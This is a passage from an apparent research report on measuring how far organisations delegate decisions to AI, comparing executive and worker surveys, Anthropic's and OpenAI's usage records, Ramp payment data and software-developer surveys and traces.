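Executive surveys have a great advantage over the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which replaces its sample every year, because researchers can question the same firms for years. The wording is also the same in all four countries. But if the researchers moved the question about personal use to keep it from influencing the next answer, later results would not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

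### Worker surveys against the five tests

The task questions come closer to measuring *u* than anything in the executive surveys, although they count the workers who use AI for a task, not the decisions AI affects. Like the BTOS supplement's questions about employees' use, they can't distinguish nominal review from a careful check.

Workers can describe their own AI use better than an executive can, but one worker's use is a poor predictor of another's. The task alone explains only about 11% of the variation in whether people use AI for it, while the task and the worker together explain 44%. A panel that asked a single claims handler about a whole department could therefore get a very misleading answer.

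The Real-Time Population Survey runs quarterly, and a paper published in September reported the results from May 2026. The survey includes employees of public agencies, which BTOS and Eurostat leave out. But each wave has usable responses from only about 3,500 workers, so an occupation that employs one worker in 500 is represented by about seven people. The researchers have to pool four waves to publish rates for detailed occupations, which would blur a sudden change in any one occupation.

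The main adoption question has kept its wording since August 2024, but the questions around it can also affect the answers. The survey used to ask people whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. In August 2025, the researchers dropped the first question for a random group, and a larger share of that group reported using AI than of those who were still asked it. Some respondents may have learned that they could skip further questions by saying they hadn't heard of generative AI. The researchers could correct for the change because they tested both versions at the same time, which the Census Bureau did not do when it reworded BTOS.

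## Records from AI providers and payment firms

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. AI companies' servers log each request and reply, and payment firms know which businesses buy AI and how much they spend. These records cover things that few respondents could report accurately, such as how many hours their AI agents ran on a given day. But an AI company's record usually ends when the output reaches the user, and whether the user has delegated a decision depends on what the user does with it.

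### How Anthropic makes its index

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the edition covering February 2026, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its public website, and another million records from its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. A Claude model answers set questions about each transcript without anyone reading it, and Anthropic publishes the totals.

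Anthropic matches conversations to the work tasks they resemble, out of the thousands in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In November 2025, the most common match was "modifying software to correct errors", at 6% of Claude.ai conversations (Anthropic 2026, *Economic primitives* edition). A match doesn't mean the user has that job. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so the headline figures mix recipes and homework with any business decisions people bring to Claude.

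The model also assigns each conversation one of five interaction types, which *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines as below. The insurance examples are invented.

| Type | Definition | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a whole task, and Claude finishes it with little or no further discussion | "Write a letter refusing this claim" | Automation |
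| Feedback loop | "Users automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed" | The same request, then "make it shorter" | Automation |
| Task iteration | "Users iterate on tasks collaboratively with Claude" | A handler and Claude revise an assessment together | Augmentation |
| Learning | "Users ask Claude for information or explanations about various topics" | "What does this exclusion clause mean?" | Augmentation |
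| Validation | "Users ask Claude for feedback on their work" | "Have I missed anything in this assessment?" | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both involve several rounds of requests, but feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation. Together they make up more than a third of Claude.ai conversations, so a small change in how the classifier separates them could move the headline automation share by several percentage points.

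### The rise and fall of directive use

| Sample from Claude.ai | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 38% for newer users, 29% for experienced ones | 44% | 53% |

The February figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which transcribes the report's charts and tables. The two groups add up to slightly less than 100% in every sample because a few conversations fit neither.

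Directive use rose by 12 points in about eight months, which Appel and colleagues saw as increased delegation of tasks to AI. They suggested that better models were getting things right the first time, or that users were learning to trust the models. Three months later, more than half of the rise had reversed. Anthropic thought that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, might have led people to work more collaboratively with Claude. It still regarded the long-term trend as upward because directive use remained above its starting point.

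Part of the movement may come from the classifier, because Anthropic changed the model that sorts the conversations before it classified the August 2025 sample. When Appel and colleagues ran the previous model on the same August data, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. They found that directive use had risen significantly with either model, so the direction of the change is fairly secure, but its size is not. The automation share rose by eight points if the new model is used for August, but by only four if the old one is. The fall in November was also four points, no larger than the difference between the two models' results on the same conversations.

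The mix of users matters too. In February 2026, people who had joined Claude less than six months earlier had directive conversations 38.1% of the time, compared with 29.4% for everyone else. If newer users went from 30% to 60% of the sample and nobody changed their habits, the directive share would rise from

0.30 × 38.1% + 0.70 × 29.4% ≈ 32.0%

to

0.60 × 38.1% + 0.40 × 29.4% ≈ 34.6%

Something like this could easily happen, because the February sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought in many first-time users.

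The gap between newer and experienced users also raises doubts about the idea that people hand over more as they grow used to AI. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that automated use might be typical of sophisticated users, but it now finds that experienced users iterate more and have more success. Similarly, Appel and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the mix of tasks, people in countries with low use of Claude were more likely to hand over complete tasks. If directive use did measure delegation, both findings would count against using adoption as a leading indicator of it, because the heaviest adopters would be delegating the least.

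There are other explanations, though. People who got poor results may have left before becoming experienced users. Experienced users may also have moved their fully delegated work to other products. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, so the Claude.ai figures could show less automation partly because the most automated work is no longer there.

### Why automation fell in business traffic

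API records show more automation than Claude.ai records do. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of API records from August 2025 showed automation, and automation still dominated in November. One would expect this of requests sent by programs, which don't need a back-and-forth conversation.

Then in March 2026 Anthropic reported that API automation had "decreased sharply" in its February sample. Anthropic didn't explain the fall directly, but much of it probably came from a change described in the same report. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sampled API records. It splits a programming job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one separately. If a developer gave Claude Code one instruction and left it to work for an hour, the job as a whole would look directive, but the separate requests might look like a long exchange or like nothing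 recognisable.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 90% of API records come from ordinary business software and 10% from Claude Code, and the classifier labels 80% of the business software records and 40% of the Claude Code records as automated. The overall automated share is 76%. If Claude Code grows to half of the records, the share falls to 60%, even though people use both products as they did before.

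According to the report, augmentation in API traffic increased only slightly. If automation fell sharply at the same time, more records must have ended up in neither group. Fragments of an agent's work might well end up there, because they contain no person for Claude to collaborate with.

An analyst using API automation as a warning indicator would therefore have seen it fall just as agents were spreading. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* had already pointed out that the split between automation and augmentation is only loosely related to agentic use, which the November data did not track separately.

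The API sample also leaves out customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, because it covers only requests that go directly to Anthropic. A bank that runs its systems on one of those clouds could process every loan application with Claude through that cloud without appearing in the index.

### Measuring autonomy

In January 2026 Anthropic added a measure of how much Claude decides on its own, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The measure sounds closer to delegation than the interaction types do. On Claude.ai the average rose from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026, according to Business Data Solutions' transcription. The change is statistically significant, but almost any change would be with a million conversations.

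The scale measures how much choice a task leaves open. Calculations and translations score low because they leave little to choose, while websites, games and presentations score high because Claude has to pick among many possible designs. But a decision can leave little room for judgment and still matter a great deal to someone. An AI system that refuses every loan to applicants below a fixed income would score low, even if nobody reviews the refusals. Conversely, a website designer may let Claude make all the design choices and still inspect every page before it goes live.

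The two measures also don't move together. In February, newer users had far more directive conversations than experienced ones, but the two groups had nearly the same average autonomy score (3.42 and 3.40).

### The June 2026 edition

By June 2026, long-running agents had become common enough that Anthropic changed how it collects the data. It now samples conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time, and a new classifier labels what each conversation produces. It also combines ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, one of its agentic products, and reports the API separately. Anyone extending the Claude.ai series would need to check how much of any change comes from adding Cowork.

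Continuous sampling improves early warning because it can detect changes too brief for business surveys to pick up. The share of tax-related conversations on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, was eight times that of an average day in May, and it dropped sharply on April 16. In the new data, personal use also rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so an alert rule would have to allow for this weekly cycle.

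Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About two thirds of this difference came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. When only conversations with Sonnet models were compared, the difference was still 0.26 points. The choice of product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, as Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and capability would suggest.

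Even these records cover only what people do inside the product. The person who generated the blog post with a single prompt might have published it unread or spent an hour rewriting it in a word processor.

Anthropic also found that people stay more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the top third of occupations by wage had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the bottom third. This is mildly reassuring, but an occupation's wage is a poor guide to the harm a mistake can do, since clerks on modest pay handle benefit claims and tenancy applications.

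### A survey linked to the records

Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and matched respondents' answers with their Claude sessions. For about 9,700 respondents, it sampled up to 20 sessions each from mid-May to early June, excluding anyone with fewer than five.

The survey asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do "entirely on its own" today, and what share it would handle in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for next year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with a larger share of automated sessions gave higher answers to both questions. They were also more optimistic about their pay, job security and autonomy at work, which fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that each step towards delegation can look sensible to the person taking it. But people who are enthusiastic about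 AI may be both more optimistic and more willing to delegate work to it. Anthropic found similar results after controlling for how long people had used Claude, though that is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm.

About 30% of the respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% are women. The automation share of women's Claude use was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after allowing for occupation, so a more balanced sample would probably show less automation.

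The survey's main drawback for measuring delegation is that it asks respondents what AI could do. A lawyer may believe that AI could handle most contracts alone and still read every clause. Since Anthropic already links answers to sessions, it could ask what respondents did with a particular output, which would provide much more new information than a general question about their habits.

### Is directive use delegation?

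Anthropic's reports often describe directive conversations as delegation, which fits everyday English. If I ask a colleague to write a letter, I have delegated the writing. But whether I have delegated a decision depends on whether anyone examines the case first. The interaction type doesn't show this, because people may examine the case even when a conversation is directive and may skip that step when it isn't.

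A claims manager who asks Claude to draft a refusal letter, then checks it against the file and rewrites half of it, has had a directive conversation but hasn't delegated a decision. A recruiter might spend forty minutes with Claude refining the criteria for a job, ask it to rank 400 applicants, and invite the top ten without opening a CV. The classifier would probably label that task iteration, which counts as augmentation, even though the recruiter let Claude's ranking decide which 390 applicants to reject.

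We can write the relation as an equation. Let d be the directive share, p the fraction of directive conversations whose output takes effect unexamined, and r the same fraction for all other conversations. The share of conversations that end in delegation is then

s = d × p + (1 − d) × r

Anthropic measures d, but nobody measures p or r. Suppose that p was 10% in August 2025 and 20% in November, while r stayed at 2%. With the published values of d, the share would have gone from

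0.39 × 0.10 + 0.61 × 0.02 ≈ 5.1%

to

0.32 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%

Delegation would have risen by half while directive use fell by seven points. Nothing in the published series can rule this out.

Even s would not equal the delegation share D, because one record does not always correspond to one decision. The recruiter's 400 applicants appear in a single conversation, while a coding agent can split one choice across dozens of API records. The records also lack a denominator because they omit decisions made without AI or with a competitor's product.

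The volume of agents' output limits how much of it people can check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. If that is 20 hours and an employee spends five hours a week reading, at least three quarters of the text goes unread. Much of it is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of decisions are delegated. But the calculation uses only logs and a reading speed, and a company could repeat it for a single class of decision, such as refunds.

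### OpenAI's records of agents

Records of agent use can show more about delegation than records of chats, because an agent may carry out the action itself. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) study Codex, the agent sold by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They describe AI as agentic to the extent that it can act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands or changing files, but they treat all Codex use as agentic and all ChatGPT use as conversational. This division is rough, because in one week of June 2026 the AI used an external tool in 60.3% of Codex turns (a request and the work that follows it) and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

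The number of weekly active Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Whether agents have become normal depends heavily on what one counts:

| | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex share of all output |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Output here means tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. Codex users generate far more tokens than people who only chat, so a minority of users in business accounts produces most of the output. A survey that counted people in June would therefore have made agents look like a niche product, even though they were dominant by output.

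The tasks also became larger. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so it leaves out the businesses whose decisions would be most important for a panel to follow.

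OpenAI's own staff look most like a sentinel site. In January 2026, teams such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. A quarterly survey could have missed the rise from 20% to 75% between two rounds. Johnston and colleagues note that outside businesses in mid-2026 resembled OpenAI in the second half of 2025, which would put the company roughly six to twelve months ahead. That lead time may not hold for ordinary firms, because OpenAI sets no limits on its employees' use of AI, trains them to use it and encourages them to share what they learn.

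OpenAI's output figures raise the same question about checking as Anthropic's. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the amount of text AI produced each month for the median employee in a legal role grew 13-fold. Someone who spent half an hour a day reading all of that text in November would have needed six and a half hours a day in June.

Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative as agents spread. They propose tracking how complex delegated tasks are, how long agents run, how many run at once, how often people reuse workflows, and how much agents produce. These measures describe the agent's work but wouldn't show whether a person examined a result before it took effect. Codex's records may include when an agent changes a file or sends a message. If they also showed whether the user had approved each action, as some coding agents' records do, they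 could be used to place some actions on the ladder. The paper doesn't report approvals, and its task categories, such as data analysis and "business-function workflows", don't separate decisions about people from other office work.

### Payments

The Ramp AI Index uses payment records. Ramp provides company cards and bill payment, and it counts the customers that pay for AI. More than half did in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). TechInformed reports 56% for July and says the index counts subscriptions to language models and coding agents, payments for API use, and cloud computing for AI.

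These rates are more than twice the Census Bureau's. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares the company's 50.4% for March 2026 with an official estimate of 18.9%. Ramp argues that surveys are often unreliable and that transactions show what businesses really do. Payment records don't rely on memory, but the index covers over 70,000 businesses that chose Ramp, and firms that run their spending through newer software may well be quicker to buy AI. The index also leaves out free tools and AI built into other software.

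Ramp has since shifted its focus from adoption to AI spending per employee, because it believes adoption is nearing 100%. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts monthly spending per employee at $11.38 for the median firm and $7,449 for the top 1%. Like hours of use, spending can keep rising after every firm has adopted AI, and Ramp can measure it every month without asking anyone to estimate it.

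Spending is still a poor guide to delegation, because many consequential decisions are cheap to automate. At two cents per screening, the six-person recruitment agency described earlier, which screens 50,000 applicants a year with AI, would pay $1,000 a year, or about $14 per employee per month. It would look like an average customer in Ramp's data, even if AI alone decided whom to reject. A software company in the top 1% might spend 500 times as much per employee but still have an engineer review every change.

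Payment data are more useful for interpreting the other records. In Ramp's first release of the new index, 41% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI, so each provider's records miss more than half of these firms. According to the FRED Blog, Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026. Its customers in mid-2026 were therefore a different group from those in autumn 2025, and some of the changes in Anthropic's index must reflect the arrival of new customers.

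### What records add, and who controls them

Despite these limits, provider records are not inferior to surveys, mainly because they capture behaviour that people cannot describe. Few managers know how many rounds of correction their staff make before accepting a draft. Records can also reveal practices that nobody thought to ask about. In its API data for February 2026, Anthropic found two groups of tasks whose share had at least doubled in three months. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was "automated trading & market ops", in which Claude monitors markets and proposes specific investments.

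A panel could use that kind of finding to choose where to look. In the trading records, Claude proposes investments, which might be step 2 of the ladder. If the customer's software places each trade as soon as the proposal arrives, it is step 4 or 5. Anthropic's log would look the same in either case, so somebody would have to ask the trading firm. The finding may also depend on very few firms, since a task needed only 300 appearances in the sample to qualify and one busy customer could supply them all.

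Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic releases only aggregate data with its reports. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which offers a public alternative, notes that earlier findings are hard to corroborate because they rely on proprietary chat data. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use, but they too received only aggregate results. Both AI companies also have a commercial interest in how their products appear, since high autonomy helps to sell agents and high augmentation reassures people who worry about their jobs.

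The companies also decide when to publish, and can stop. Anthropic released its February 2026 figures 40 days after the sample closed, which is quick for a report of this size. It has since published other research on work, including *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and found few layoffs but reduced hiring. But in mid-November the index's dashboard still listed June 26 as Anthropic's last update. The company could by then track Claude use by the hour, while the public index had shown nothing new for almost five months.

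## Surveys and traces of software developers

Software development is the natural first place to look for the delegation of decisions to AI, because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records, some of them public. Many teams also have an explicit approval step. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve, and the change joins the shared code only when somebody merges it. Few insurers or recruiters keep such a clear record of who approved each decision.

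Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, reported in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of American workers had used generative AI for work by May 2026. Developers therefore seem to be about three years ahead of American workers as a whole in adopting AI, though people who volunteer for a programming website's survey may be keener on new tools than most developers.

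### How often developers use AI

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) was open to anyone and drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. In late June, Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) invited readers of the company's blog to take part. The survey stayed open for seven weeks, and the company published the results on October 6. The questions on attitudes to AI got about 14,400 answers, fewer than half the total, so the results for those questions might have differed if everyone had answered them.

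In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. About a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day using AI. Daily use can't rise much further among people who already use these tools, and hours can fall when a developer stops reading what an agent writes.

The adoption question also changed in 2026, which breaks the series. From 2023 to 2025 it was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The 2026 version covers "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" and includes a list of tools to tick. Stack Overflow also stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) instead uses respondents who create code as a primary part of their job, who may be a slightly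 different group. Outsiders can make such adjustments because Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers without names.

Two other large surveys cover similar ground. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's research programme on how organisations build and release software, combined nearly 5,000 survey responses with more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Google's *2025 state of AI-assisted software development* (2025) reports that the survey ran from June 13 to July 21, 2025, and found AI adoption of 95%, although Google has also given the figure as 90%. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025. It weighted the answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, but its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025)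 acknowledges that JetBrains customers may still have been more likely to respond.

DORA's *Survey Questions* asks how many AI models people use at work, from one to "5 or more", and how far they have customised their main AI tool. It also asks how much they rely on AI for particular tasks, including code review. The code review item is more useful for a panel than another adoption rate, because a team could use AI both to write its code and to check it. But a team that relies on AI for review may still have a person read every line afterwards.

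### Agents, trust and review

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, run in late April 2026 and shorter than the company's annual survey. When asked "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", 59% said yes, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The share using no AI of any kind also rose, from 14% to 21%, which is odd for a year in which AI was spreading quickly. The two samples probably differed, so the near-doubling of agent use is only rough.

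The same survey found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and that 60% block agents from making system changes without approval. These are among the few published answers from developers about control, but they don't measure the delegation of decisions. A developer who lets an agent run all night may study the result in the morning, and one who approves every command may never read the finished code.

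Stack Overflow's annual survey asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
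| Not sure, or no AI use | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025. The question's wording changed between the two surveys, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether trust has grown. The 6.6% is more interesting because that answer mentions decisions. If the wording stays the same in 2027, a rise in that figure would be worth following up. The most popular answer doesn't show whether people who can easily verify the output actually do so, which a panel needs to measure.

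DORA's respondents were fairly wary too. In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal" and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. Wary developers can still let code through unchecked when there is too much to read. Sonar surveyed over 1,100 developers in October 2025, and its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) identifies verification as the new problem now that AI writes code so quickly. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible given how fast agents' output has grown at OpenAI and Anthropic.

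One business survey covers the release of software without human review. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they already allow some changes to production (the live systems that customers use) based on automated checks alone, or are building systems to allow this within a year. The figure was 75% in July, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published by the technology news site VentureBeat.

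This is close to the right question, but it combines what organisations do with what they plan to do. Suppose that in July 25% allowed such changes and 50% planned to, and that in August 35% allowed them and 21% planned to. The published figure would fall from 75% to 56% while actual delegation rose by ten points. A drop of 19 points in a month could also be partly chance. The standard error of the difference would be about ten points with 40 respondents in each wave, and nearly seven with 100. Splitting the question in two would be easy and would make the series far more useful.

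### Where developers would draw the line

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They emailed a random sample of 8,000, stratified across roles, teams and regions, and 1,193 (14.9%) replied. This is a better way to recruit than an open call, but the analysis covers only 448 people, or 5.6% of those invited, because the researchers had to drop incomplete, careless and empty answers. The largest group they dropped, 412 people, wrote nothing substantial in reply to the two open questions the study depends on.

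Those questions asked where developers wanted AI "to play the biggest role" over the next one to three years, and which parts of their work they did "not want AI to handle and why". The researchers split the replies into 1,535 statements about particular tasks. Three language models from different companies placed each statement on a five-level scale, and the researchers used the level that most of the models chose. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 participants by hand and agreed closely with the models.

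The scale resembles the five-step ladder. At its third level, AI produces the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it. At the fourth, AI goes ahead unless the developer stops it, and at the fifth, people are hardly involved. In 74% of statements, developers wouldn't go beyond the third level. In the other 26%, they would let AI proceed without required approval, with 10% at the fourth level and 16% at the fifth. In most of these, they would also give up the veto.

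Willingness varied a lot by task. Compared with ordinary development work, the odds of accepting a higher level were 67% higher for testing, code review and security, but 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for work such as mentoring and communication. Developers were thus most willing to hand over the category that includes testing and review, which matters because these are the checks on everyone else's code. Within that category, many would let AI generate tests or scan for security holes, but they wanted to keep approval over code review.

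Several correlations suggest what might lead people to delegate. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI decide. The odds were 20% higher for each standard deviation in how demanding the task felt, which would turn a 50% chance into about 55%. If agents produce more code than reviewers can comfortably read, review becomes more demanding, and reviewers could become more willing to hand it over to AI. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether that happens.

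Developers with more AI experience also accepted more autonomy, but experienced users of Claude.ai hand over whole tasks less often than newer ones. People may accept autonomy in principle and still work closely with a chatbot, but the contrast is a reason not to treat experience as a proxy for delegation.

The study's main weakness is that it records what developers wish for rather than what they do. The 26% is a share of statements about work over the next few years, at one company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI. A developer who insists on approving every change may still approve the next one without reading it.

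### Instructions that agents leave on GitHub

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) looks for delegation in files that people write for their agents. A "skill" file describes a job, when the agent should do it, and how. Many developers publish such files on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Lee and colleagues argue that writing one takes a deliberate commitment, whereas someone can start a conversation with a chatbot on a whim.

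They began with 3.8 million skill files that 195,841 accounts had made public by July 2026. They removed files that they could not retrieve, that had no instructions or very short descriptions, or that were not in English. A language model then picked out the files related to work, and after removing duplicates the researchers had 887,568. They converted each file's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, did the same for 17,951 work tasks from O\*NET, and measured how similar the two were. An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks:

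A = Σ(wₜ × sₜ) / Σwₜ

Here sₜ is how closely task t matches the published skills and wₜ is how important the task is to the occupation. The resulting scores rank 748 occupations. They aren't percentages and have no natural zero, so a score twice as high doesn't mean twice as much delegation.

The ranking is closer to measures of what AI can technically do than to measures of chatbot use, and it differs sharply from older forecasts of which jobs were most open to automation. Scores rise with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay among those that need a master's or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have enough power over their own work to resist turning it into instructions. The researchers found the same patterns in a second collection of skills, from the marketplace of the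 AI agent Manus.

The study's "delegated exposure" is broader than delegation as defined here. One skill file might have an agent check a customer's complaint, prepare a refund and wait for approval, while another might have it pay the refund at once. Their descriptions could be nearly identical and would match the same O\*NET task, although only the second file delegates the decision. A file also doesn't show whether anyone has used it, and one popular skill may run a million times while a thousand others go unused. The people who write these files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, so a skill for screening tenants may be a programmer's demonstration that no letting agent has seen.

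The files contain the agent's full instructions, so researchers could classify whether each one requires a person's approval before the agent sends, pays, rejects or deletes anything. The share of files that don't would directly measure how people design their agents. Repeating this every few months would show whether approval steps were disappearing, but not whether people were approving actions without checking them.

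### Watching people work

Researchers have to watch people work to find out whether they examine AI's output. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded their screens and kept the agent's logs.

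The assignment was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data didn't include who had left, a fact stated in the instructions. If simply told to do the assignment, the agent would invent a stand-in for leaving from facts such as working patterns, then "predict" it from the same facts. The model would look more than 90% accurate while revealing nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

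People who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were also more likely to hand in an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's choices, which meant they got less done. Novices more often copied what they were given and did only a superficial review. A study of twenty people working for half an hour each can't establish how common these behaviors are at work, and the authors present their findings as hypotheses.

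Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but raters didn't judge their work to be better. These results still matter for every survey in this section, because questions about trust and willingness may be poor predictors of what people let through. Observing a small sample of respondents would show how well their answers predict their behavior.

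### One code change from request to release

Suppose an online shop has been charging some customers twice for delivery, and a developer asks an AI agent to fix it. The existing instruments could record most of what follows:

| Step | What happens | What could record it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The developer describes the fault to the agent | The AI provider's log; survey questions on daily use |
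| 2. Writing | The agent edits files and runs commands, perhaps asking permission | The agent's log; survey questions on autopilot |
| 3. Proposal | The developer or agent opens a pull request | The shop's code archive, which is public only for open projects |
| 4. Testing | Software checks that the shop's website still works | The test results |
| 5. Review | A colleague clicks "approve" | The archive, with a name and a time |
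| 6. Release | Customers start using the new code | The release log; VentureBeat's question on automated checks |
| 7. Correction | The shop undoes the change if it causes trouble | The archive and fault reports |

The gap is in step 5, where a colleague who spends twenty minutes on the change leaves the same record as one who approves it between two meetings. Comments on the pull request are some evidence of reading, but a good change may need none, and an AI reviewer may have written them. The time between proposal and approval doesn't help much either, because the request may have been waiting in a queue.

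Records are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was careful. A person who approves 40 changes of 300 lines each in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 2.4 seconds per line. At 400 such changes, that falls to about a quarter of a second. Nobody can examine unfamiliar code at that speed, so most of those approvals are delegation, regardless of the company's rules. A firm could run this calculation on its own archive every week.

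Data on permission requests at step 2 can overstate or understate delegation. Under the definition used here, a developer who turns the requests off but later reads the finished change has delegated nothing, while one who approves forty commands one by one and then merges the code unread has delegated the change. A rising rate of automatic approval inside coding agents would be a reason to look at step 5, but it could also mean that developers have sensibly moved their checking to the end.

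Some code changes are never seen by a second person. In the Stack Overflow survey, the share of respondents working alone as freelancers or sole proprietors rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026. If that reflects a real trend and not just a different set of volunteers, more code now gets read only if one person is willing to read it.

The content of a change also matters. Fixing a delivery charge is one decision, but changing a program that scores loan applications determines thousands of later ones. A lender could keep the same software, staff and official rules while an agent rewrites the refusal threshold and a tired reviewer approves it. A panel that counts all merged changes equally would miss this, so it should separately track changes to code used to make decisions about people.

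### Do developers foretell other sectors?

The best argument that developers give early warning for other occupations is that AI companies sell much the same agents for office work. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams began using the coding agent Codex within months. Lee and colleagues' skill files, mostly written by technical people, cover nearly the full range of occupations. Developers also work in every industry. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and 35% in government. These groups are small, since 1,100 people were spread over at least 13 industries, but a bank's developers could be the first of its staff to let agents act, and its managers would see them do it.

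However, code has two safety features that most office decisions lack. Automated tests catch many faults before release, and a team can often undo a bad change within minutes, so skipping human review is more reasonable. No test can show that an AI system rejected the right 390 job applicants, and the firm will probably never hear from those it should have interviewed. If managers in other sectors understand this, delegation there could come much later than in software, or stop at a lower level.

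Developers also build and adjust the tools they use, so they can add a check where they see agents fail. Choudhuri and colleagues found that the typical developer would let AI produce code and then approve it, but would allow AI only to make suggestions in design and human-facing work. Much of the important work in hiring or lending resembles the second kind, so even the early adopters would keep people in charge of the kinds of decisions that other sectors mostly make.

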